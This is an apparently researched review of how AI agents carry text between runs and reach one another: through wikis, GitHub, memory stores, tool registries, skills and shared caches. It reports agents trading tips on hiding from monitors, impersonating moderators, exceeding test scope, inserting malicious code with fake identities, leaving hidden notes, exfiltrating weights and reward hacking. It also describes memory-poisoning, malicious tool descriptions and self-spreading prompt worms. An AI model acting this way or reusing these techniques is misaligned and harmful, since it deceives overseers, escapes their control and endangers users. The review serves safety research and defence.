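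The agents' motives are also harder to judge than in the July attack. Most of what they wrote was meant to help them with their task, which suggests reward hacking. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Von Arx and colleagues also found that some impersonated the site's moderators. Hiding from people is closer to scheming than fooling an automated scorer is, but without seeing the agents' reasoning, it is hard to tell whether they had any aim beyond their scores.

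Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) warns that channels like this could help AI systems develop misaligned goals. The wiki shows that agents can create such a channel, but the published findings don't show them using it to adopt new goals.

The wiki case weakens the explanation that the agents in the July attack behaved as they did because OpenAI had asked them to hack something. Mowshowitz points out that the wiki agents had an entirely harmless task. Ars Technica described that task as probably a test of hacking ability, but the posts concern ordinary web research.

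Mowshowitz also thinks the wiki explains a naming habit on the main board in July, where agents chose names for their position in an alphabetical list. The similarity is weak evidence of a link, because a model could work out either trick by looking at a sorted list, and the tricks had different uses. The wiki agents' trick was meant to keep a page from being deleted, while the July agents' names made messages easier to see. Von Arx and colleagues believe the two groups were probably separate.

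### Offers and accounts on GitHub

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI, a government body that tests AI models, ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and had records of what the agents did in each run. In 10 runs, agents acted on the live internet, outside the scope of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions in all.

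One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left accounts and other material, with instructions for reusing them. Later agents found and used these.

This is one of the clearest known cases of one run helping another through a public website. The first agent wrote material explicitly meant for other agents, and it survived until they found it. They understood it well enough to use the accounts. As with the stolen key in OpenAI's repository, they could not have worked out the login details themselves.

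AISI says no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. Each ran on a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems, but AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. GitHub then became a shared store between otherwise separate runs, though it would not have appeared on a list of resources inside AISI's network.

The problem was concentrated in one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
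|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Some later agents could build on its material, so the runs were not independent.

In the most serious incident, which was part of the same effort, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left instructions where it expected AI systems outside the test to find and follow them. AISI found no evidence that the instructions caused harm.

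AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. For the test, AISI had switched off the developers' usual filters against hacking, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Even with transcripts, which show much more than public posts do, AISI was unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

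The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It needed the owner's cooperation to clear the shared store, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope when AISI published its report.

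### Working out who ran an agent

AISI knew which agents were its own, but the researchers who found the German wiki had to infer where the agents came from, and most of their evidence was suggestive rather than conclusive.

ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI often uses Azure, so the addresses are one clue that the agents were OpenAI's, but they don't rule out anyone else because many other organisations also use Azure.

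The names that agents gave themselves were another clue to their origin. Nolan reports that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone could have chosen such a name, but a prankster would have had no obvious reason to post thousands of answers to questions about US statistics on a site that almost nobody read.

The wiki also logs its visitors. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, and 33 of them visited on 26 June. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably discovered the board and intervened. The visits are good evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki, but weaker evidence that OpenAI stopped the agents, because the task might simply have ended.

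OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Posts not covered by that confirmation have become harder to attribute since the study appeared, because the agents' names and phrases are now public and anyone can imitate them. Some fake posts have already appeared. A post that a site's own history dates to before 4 September is therefore better evidence than one that appeared later.

### Further websites

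Within hours of the study's publication, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the study had not mentioned. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he had told his AI agent to search for the unusual names and phrases in the published data. By 10 September, he and other volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these sites had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company.

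The table below lists some of the better-described cases. The first three come from *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), and the last from *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

| Website | Reported activity |
|---|---|
| A high school teacher's chemistry wiki | Close to 30 edits between May and July, with links to help other agents |
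| Simple text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa |
| Vanderbilt University's public page of visitor statistics | Agents' queries for crime data, including one person's access key, in a log that anyone could read |
| Wikimedia's wikis | Unapproved edits, almost all of them tests, on pages that general readers would not see |

Agents created the Vanderbilt log by repeatedly requesting a web page. The log exposed a working key to anyone who looked, whether or not the agents meant other agents to read it. The key gave access to an FBI site for public crime statistics, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private database.

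The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the findings of its own investigation on 5 October. It said only that it believed OpenAI had operated the agents. The agents had also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that they had compromised its systems or data.

Searches like the volunteers' are biased towards agents that resemble those already found. If another company's agent used ordinary names, it would be much easier to miss. The repeated appearance of OpenAI's name is therefore not good evidence that other companies' agents behave better.

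### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, did not mention the wiki. Five days later, OpenAI replied to questions from members of Congress, and Mowshowitz argues that one of those questions clearly called for the information. OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after Reuters and the researchers made it public.

Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company also called for more openness about such incidents. OpenAI said the industry had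 no standard for disclosing them.

Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up. Willison found that idea puzzling because the evidence was already on public websites. But the evidence was hard to find without knowing where to look, and it stayed out of public discussion until September because OpenAI said nothing about it.

Von Arx doubted that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. Disclosure might have pressured OpenAI to search its other shared services before it resumed testing on 7 July. But only OpenAI could have found the boards in the package repository, because outsiders could not see inside it. If OpenAI's staff visited the wiki in June, the company already had the warning. The timeline by Von Arx and colleagues also includes a security alert at OpenAI on 27 June about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to evaluations and decided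 not to stop the run. This suggests that OpenAI's internal response mattered at least as much as public disclosure.

It was unclear whether EU law set a deadline for OpenAI to report the wiki incident. Nolan reports that the EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. If that rule applied and OpenAI knew about the wiki on 21 June, its report was due by 6 July. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for other kinds of events but not for this one. In the United States, no law required disclosure.

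On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary reporting system, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had already told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should extend existing transparency laws to cover such events. The Wikimedia Foundation announced what it had found on its own sites 19 days after OpenAI published its framework.

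## Experiments on agent memory and reused outputs

Experiments can compare the same task with and without a stored note, which incident records mostly don't allow. Researchers published many such experiments on agent memory in 2026, but in most of them an outsider, rather than the agent, decided what the note should achieve.

### How text gets from one session into the next

When an agent with long-term memory starts a session, software searches the memory store for entries that look relevant to the task and adds them to the model's context. The model plans, uses its tools and finishes the task. Something from the session then goes into the store, where later searches can find it.

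*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of writing to an agent's memory. In some systems, such as ChatGPT, the model calls a memory tool and chooses the words itself. In others, a separate memory manager, often another AI model, monitors the session and selects what to keep, so the agent can leave text for later sessions without deciding to save it.

Most systems also rework what they store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source memory systems. Mem0 extracts short facts from each session, and A-MEM writes notes and links them together. Graphiti builds a graph of things and their relations. Letta arranges memory in levels, with a small core that it supplies in every session. Memora links facts to the episodes they came from. This processing can change what a note means. For example, "regions.csv has moved from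 data to archive" might become "regional files are in the archive folder", which covers more files than the writer checked.

Many systems choose entries for a new session by converting the request and every stored entry into lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. They then retrieve the few entries closest to the request. Other systems ask an AI model to choose the entries, and some load them all. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the software put the retrieved entries before the user's request.

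Stored text can change an action from this point on, because the model now reads it before choosing its first tool. The overall chance that it does so is

s × r × u

where s is the chance that the text survives writing, r the chance that a later session retrieves it, and u the chance that the model then acts on it. If the three are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the text changes 18% of later sessions. A defence can work by lowering any one of them.

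### Planted preferences and the choice of tools

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether a planted memory could change which tools an agent uses. They built agents from GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two common software frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They selected 36 real tools from each framework's library and gave each tool a safe and a risky version. The agents' instructions favoured the safe version, and a label described the risky one as harmful.

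The attacker in this experiment could only interact with the agent through ordinary conversation, and used it to get the agent to store a preference for the risky tool. The researchers then cleared the conversation and gave the agent a normal task, so only the memory store could carry the preference over.

When their memory held a planted preference for a risky tool, agents chose that tool in 97–100% of tasks. They never chose it when their memory was empty or harmless. A planted preference about the order of steps, which could, for example, put a transfer before its audit, succeeded in 53–69% of tasks. The preference for the risky tool still worked after more than 30 further rounds. Agents told to correct themselves relapsed when a later task retrieved the memory.

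The standard set-up favoured the attack by instructing agents to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. When Xu and colleagues removed that instruction, agents still chose the risky tool at least 94% of the time. Adding 100 harmless memories to the store lowered the rate only to 92–100%.

Summarising the conversation before saving it helped more, because the preference then survived in only 61–64% of cases. Whenever it did survive, the agent followed it.

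Xu and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores. The full version adds an instruction that the rules take priority. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which agents still chose the risky tool.

| Framework | Model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and a priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | GPT-5 mini | 100 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
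| LangChain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 2.8 |
| LangChain | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 63.9 |
| LlamaIndex | GPT-5 mini | 97.2 | 94.4 | 5.6 |
| LlamaIndex | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 94.4 | 58.3 |
| LlamaIndex | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the full defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the risky tool in 2.8% of tasks in one framework and 58.3% in the other. A developer who tested only the first framework would have badly overestimated the protection. In most failures, the context contained both the rule and the preference, and the model treated a strongly worded preference as if it were a rule.

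### Memories that stay dormant

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues published experiments on false memories that have no effect until a later request makes them relevant. The attacker controls a document, such as a web page or an email, that the user asks an assistant to read. Text in the document tries to make the assistant save something false about the user, such as a preference for a particular brand. The document is no longer present when the memory takes effect.

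The researchers tested six models on 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. In 200 of these, the false memory was meant to change how an agent would later use its tools, and the table gives the results for that group as percentages. To measure later use evenly, the researchers themselves added false memories to the store. The last two columns count only sessions in which the memory was retrieved.

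| Model | Saved by the model's own memory tool | Saved by a separate manager | Acted on during a related task | Acted on during an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 60 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 59.0 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 80 | 11 |

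An earlier, simpler attack made GPT-5.4 save the memory in only 3% of cases, so the 97% rate depends heavily on how well the attacker worded the text. The agent retrieved the memory in 94–98% of tasks on a related topic and 13–18% of tasks on an unrelated one. Across all three stages, the false memory changed the agent's actions in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

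Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the false memory, but once the memory was in its store, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. The model was evidently much more likely to reject false information in a stranger's document than in its own memory.

Warnings in the models' standing instructions had mixed results. One automatically refined warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories about conversational preferences from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% after the attackers adapted their text to the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case. Software that scans incoming documents for planted text also did well, but it would not scan notes that the agent wrote itself.

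*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports similar results from a broader set of tests. Six classes of memory attack on two agents succeeded 50% of the time on average. The attacks succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote memory more readily, and existing defences against prompt injection protected the agents only partially.

### One planted text in five memory systems

Yang and colleagues varied the memory system while keeping the planted text the same. They attached a malicious instruction to one tool result in an agent's first session, then let the agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, continue with ordinary tasks such as email and banking. They used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions each. The percentages in the table are shares of the later sessions.

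| Memory system | Retrieved the text | Acted on it, of those that retrieved it | Acted on it, of all later sessions | The same, after attackers refined the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it (for Mem0, 0.567 × 0.139 ≈ 0.079). Graphiti did well because of how it retrieves memories. In one banking run, its store held the instruction word for word, but a search returned only relations between entities, which did not include the instruction.

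When an agent acted on the text, the system could save a record of that session, which gave later sessions another copy to find. Such copies appeared in 18–40% of the sessions that retrieved the original text or a copy descended from it. A defender who deletes only the original entry may therefore leave the instruction in place, and needs records of where each entry came from to find the other copies.

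The effect was weaker when Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 harmless earlier conversations into each store and mixed tasks from different fields. Agents then acted on the text in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and in none of those that used Letta. Even so, 45% of the sequences that used Memora included at least one affected session. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmless memories made little difference, perhaps because the planted preference named the tool that the task needed, which made it easy to retrieve.

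### When the agent writes the note itself

In all these experiments, an attacker plants the text and the agent is the victim. A misaligned model would choose to write the text itself, so the numbers have different implications for defending against one.

Saving the text would usually be easier for a misaligned model than for an attacker, because the model has permission to write and picks its own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance to planted documents would therefore offer no protection. The results for retrieval and use carry over better, since a later session sees the same entry whoever wrote it. They may still overstate how often a model would succeed, because the attackers could try many wordings and keep the best, while an instance that leaves a note normally ends before it can learn whether the note worked. None of these experiments measures whether a model would want to leave a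 note. The experiments by Das and colleagues came closer, because the agents composed their own notes, but the researchers had supplied the misaligned aim.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with no attacker and no harmful aim. A model did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking, and the model wrote a note about this. In a new session, the same model was given a high-stakes task, such as changing how a company makes payments, where it should have asked or run a check first.

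With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66–81% of sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%. Without memory, both skipped it less than 1% of the time. When given a transcript of the earlier conversation instead of its note, the model usually skipped the check less often, at rates of 10–60%. The transcript shows that the user was talking about a to-do file, which the notes tended to leave out. For example, one note began "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said.

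Liang and colleagues found a similar effect on reward hacking. Models first spent ten sessions on legitimate repairs, keeping notes as they worked. In these repairs, correct code was failing an outdated test, and the right response was to update the test. The models then attempted a benchmark whose tests contradict its instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of tasks with its notes and 29% without them. Claude Fable 5 cheated in 19% with its notes and 18% without them.

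A note that made later instances misbehave therefore does not show that its writer was misaligned. Reading the notes may not reveal the danger. They contained nothing malicious, and the judge's assessment of a note's breadth did not consistently predict how much unsafe behaviour followed.

### Agents that did not know their store was shared

The memory experiments so far concern persistence. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) instead studied coordination between agents running at the same time. Four agents each received a short arithmetic problem and a store, which their instructions described as part of the workspace, and nothing they received mentioned other agents.

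Two of the four agents each had half of the same problem. In one case, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither was given the other's number. They could succeed only if each saved its own result and found the other's.

Pairs of agents running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when they shared a store, and in none when each agent had a private store that looked identical. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment without seeing the original system and got 47 successes with the shared store and none with private stores. Only the sharing differed between the two conditions, so the experiment isolates the channel more cleanly than most studies of agents do.

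Models varied widely in whether they wrote anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, one of the paired agents saved its result in only 10 of 50 trials, and no pair succeeded. When the researchers put both results in the store beforehand, 48 of 50 pairs succeeded. Reading was rarely the obstacle for any model. In the main study, an agent read another's entry in 493 of the 501 trials in which it had seen one listed.

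Whether agents read each other's entries also depended heavily on a routine instruction in their prompt to "check your workspace again before submitting". Removing it reduced the number of trials in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents still looked at the store once, but at the start, when it was empty.

The prompt described the store as a way to avoid repeated work, which gave the agents an innocent reason to save their results. The problems also gave the two halves matching labels, so an agent could recognise the value it needed. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether any agent wrote for another's benefit. Their result shows that a shared store can link agents without any such intention, and a misaligned model could use the same path.

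### The Claude Opus 4 tests

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes how the company tested the model, includes findings from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. Apollo examined an early snapshot of the model, saved before training was complete, and found instances of it "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" on its own initiative, in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The snapshot also fabricated legal documents and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot.

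The conditions encouraged such behaviour. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and in none did it use ordinary instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The snapshot also had a serious fault that made it too ready to obey harmful instructions, and Anthropic thought this fault explained most of the results. Artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., made it hard to judge how the model would act in real use. Apollo's summary does not give the number of notes or describe a later instance reading one. Of the five steps, the tests provide evidence for the writing step, by a model under pressure.

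Anthropic did not repeat these tests on the finished model. It believed, based on its own similar scenarios, that the model behaved roughly like others already in use.

Some of Anthropic's tests examined how a model responds to stored information. In one, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it had already copied itself out of the company's servers without permission, and pointed it to a file of notes on its earlier efforts. The model read the notes and continued without asking whether it should. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to a user who, in this scenario, was a past instance of the model. The behaviour was still largely present in the finished model, although it rarely began such an escape itself. Because the instructions also told the model to continue, the test does not show how it would have responded to the notes alone.

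In another scenario, Claude Opus 4 discovered that Anthropic was about to retrain it to develop weapons for a Russian mercenary group. It sent a copy of its weights to an outside organisation, then wrote a log explaining its reasons to future instances. Claude did not try to keep this log secret, unlike the notes Apollo found. Anthropic saw such behaviour only in extreme and implausible circumstances.

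Later system cards report milder findings, though from different tests. Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, and these were attempts to complete the user's task. It found no long-term strategic deception, a category that should include secret notes to later instances if the monitoring could recognise them.

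AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the system card discusses a study of a deliberately misaligned model that used external memory to evade oversight. The alignment audit failed to detect it.

### Outputs that become training data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues tested whether training on a model's outputs could pass on traits that the outputs never mention, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes became fond of cats too. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the team also found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

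The teacher's trait generally did not pass to a student built from a different base model, so a developer can reduce the risk by generating training data with an unrelated model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes this transfer to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be weak or absent when a developer trains all of the model's weights.

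In these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher the trait, collected the numbers and trained the student on them, so the teacher did not choose to influence the student. A misaligned model could influence another model this way only if its developer trained a related model on its outputs.

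## Studies of tool registries, tool descriptions and caches

Most of what an agent reads from its memory store came from its own earlier sessions, but tool descriptions and skills usually come from outside publishers.

### How a tool description reaches the model

An agent's software usually loads the descriptions of all its tools into the model's context before the user asks for anything. The descriptions stay there even if the model never calls the tools, so the description of one tool can affect how the model uses another.

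A tool's description can include legitimate instructions. For example, a weather tool's description may tell the model to supply a city instead of a postcode. Harmful instructions appear in the same plain text, and nothing in the format distinguishes them from legitimate ones. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports that agents often choose tools from their descriptions without considering what the tools do. Skills consist largely of instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that an agent loads a skill's main file into its context, and that this file can direct the agent to run scripts or call other tools with the agent's own permissions.

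Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured in *MCPTox* how often models obey malicious tool descriptions. They used 45 real tool servers with a total of 353 tools. In each test, they added an invented tool with a malicious description, then gave the model an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model used one of the legitimate tools to carry out the harmful instruction in the description. Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

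Every model refused less than 3% of the time. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction or tried to call the invented tool itself, so the user would have received no warning. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions better.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave quite differently. The rates also depend on text the researchers wrote for the study. Older benchmarks had placed malicious instructions in tool results, and when the researchers reused those instructions in tool descriptions, the success rate was close to zero.

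### Descriptions that change after approval

Users usually review a tool when they install it, but the server can send a different description later. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server turns harmful after gaining its users' trust. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, reports that the software connecting agents to tools did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

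In August 2026, the protocol's official public registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 51.1% of those 8,900 had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. For at least half of the servers that changed, the first change came on the day they appeared, so a user's review could be out of date almost immediately.

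The registry listed 370 servers that had moved to a different host but kept the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and reported much slower change. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers with a single version. The 4,547 servers that changed in Kraishan's study make up 21% of the whole registry, and Bharti found that about 19% of entries changed over 89 days.

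Neither study tracked changes in the text that models read. The registry's summary of each server is at most 100 characters long. The server itself supplies the description of each tool, and the registry keeps no versions of these descriptions. A server's operator could rewrite all of them without leaving a trace in the registry's history.

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, which puts the likely rate of obvious cases below 0.03%. The search recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and if only those were properly checked, the upper limit rises to about 0.09%. The search would also have missed disguised instructions, and the published code may differ from what a live server sends. Models may be vulnerable to this attack, but there is little sign that anyone was using it openly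 in the official registry.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers have used skill registries far more. The best-studied is ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that became popular in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a study of all 66,157 skills that were public on ClawHub on 20 April. Automated analysis flagged 2,473 of them. The researchers ran the flagged skills under observation, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed that 627 were malicious, or 0.95% of all the skills. Two publishers accounted for 552 of the malicious skills, and all 552 were no longer on ClawHub when the researchers checked again.

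Other counts vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) examined skills on ClawHub and reports that the platform's own signals labelled more than 30% of them suspicious or malicious. Counts based on human review are much lower. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases among about 150,000 skills from seven registries, or roughly 0.27%. *Technical Report* (2026) reports 76 on ClawHub, counting copies separately. The confirmed counts are minimums because reviewers examined only skills that software had flagged.

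That software is unreliable. ClawHub displays results from three scanners, and Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two reviewers then labelled a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Individual scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, though not all of those skills were malicious. User feedback rarely helps, since 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

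*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and attributed most of them to a few large campaigns that used familiar kinds of software attack. This suggests that the attackers were human, though an account name does not show whether a person or an agent wrote a skill.

Some of these skills were designed for persistence. One set every later session of the agent to fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others rewrote the agent's prompt to describe the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent". Removing such a skill from the registry protects future users but does not undo changes it has already made to a user's machine.

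### How far instructions spread in AgentWorm

A worm is a program or text that copies itself from one system to the next. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text could do this among agents on OpenClaw, a platform with more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. By default, each agent can edit its own instruction files, which load at the start of every session. Agents can also install skills and talk to one another in shared chat channels.

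On an isolated network, the researchers put the text into one agent's instruction file by hand, then let that agent interact with a second one. A trial succeeded only if the second agent saved the text in its own instruction file, carried out a harmful command after a restart, and passed the text on when it received an ordinary prompt. Across five models, 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5.

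In further tests, the researchers let the text pass from agent to agent up to five times. They used MiniMax M2.5, the most susceptible model, so other models would probably produce shorter chains.

| How the text reached the next agent | Success across five models | Average number of agents reached in a row, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Through a skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| Through a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
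| Through a direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

Text sent in direct messages spread least far because each agent had to write it out again, and it became vaguer and less commanding along the way. When an agent recommends a skill or shares a web address, it passes on only a pointer to the text, so the text stays the same. In all 90 persistence trials, the saved text was still in the instruction file after five restarts.

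A 63% success rate would keep the text spreading if each agent met more than about 1.6 others, according to the 1/p rule of Papadopoulos and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round and projected that nearly all of the 40,000 instances would become infected. They expected real spread to be slower than in their tests, because other traffic in real channels may distract the agents, and people there may notice a strange request.

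Written warnings helped somewhat. The most specific set reduced the success rate from 65% to 37% in the four models tested. Restricting the commands that an agent could run blocked all the harmful commands, but agents still saved the text and passed it on at close to the usual rates, so a company that looked only for harmful commands would have wrongly concluded that the worm was gone.

Running all of an agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the spread entirely. The agent could still try to edit its instruction file, but the edit disappeared with the sandbox at the end of the session. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could analyse turned this setting on, although few of the files came from deployments known to be active.

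The sandbox worked because the text could not persist anywhere outside it. OpenAI's agents also ran in sandboxes, but their messages persisted in an external package repository.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the text and started each outbreak themselves, so their results show how readily agents accept and repeat instructions from others, but not whether a model would start an outbreak on its own. The 82% rate for skills is a reason to control which agents can publish skills that other agents install.

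### Prompts and answers in shared caches

A model provider can reuse an entry in its prompt cache when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. If customers share this cache, an unusually fast reply can reveal that another customer recently sent that text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. To check whether customers shared a cache, they had one user send a long random prompt and another send a prompt with the same beginning. They collected 250 response times this way and 250 for entirely new prompts, then tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance could explain.

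Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. For its chat model GPT-4o mini, OpenAI shared cached prompts only within a customer's organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported their results.

Customers can still end up sharing a cache when they reach a provider through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many different models. The provider may see only the gateway's account and treat all the gateway's customers as one. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept customers' caches separate when customers connected directly. When the same requests went through the gateway OpenRouter under its default settings, all three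 showed some sharing, although for OpenAI it affected only 4.8% of requests. The caches were separate again when customers supplied their own account keys.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran five open-source gateways, none of which gave each customer a separate account with the provider by default. When two customers shared an account, all five gateways let one customer detect text that the other had sent. On OpenRouter, the researchers found sharing for 12 of 28 popular models, which carried 33.7% of the traffic they were studying. The 12 is a minimum, because one model tested negative and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested.

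The boundary between customers fails here at the gateway, where the provider loses track of which customer sent a request. Sun and colleagues estimated that separating customers' private text, while still sharing public text such as standard instructions, would raise costs by only 1.7–2.5%.

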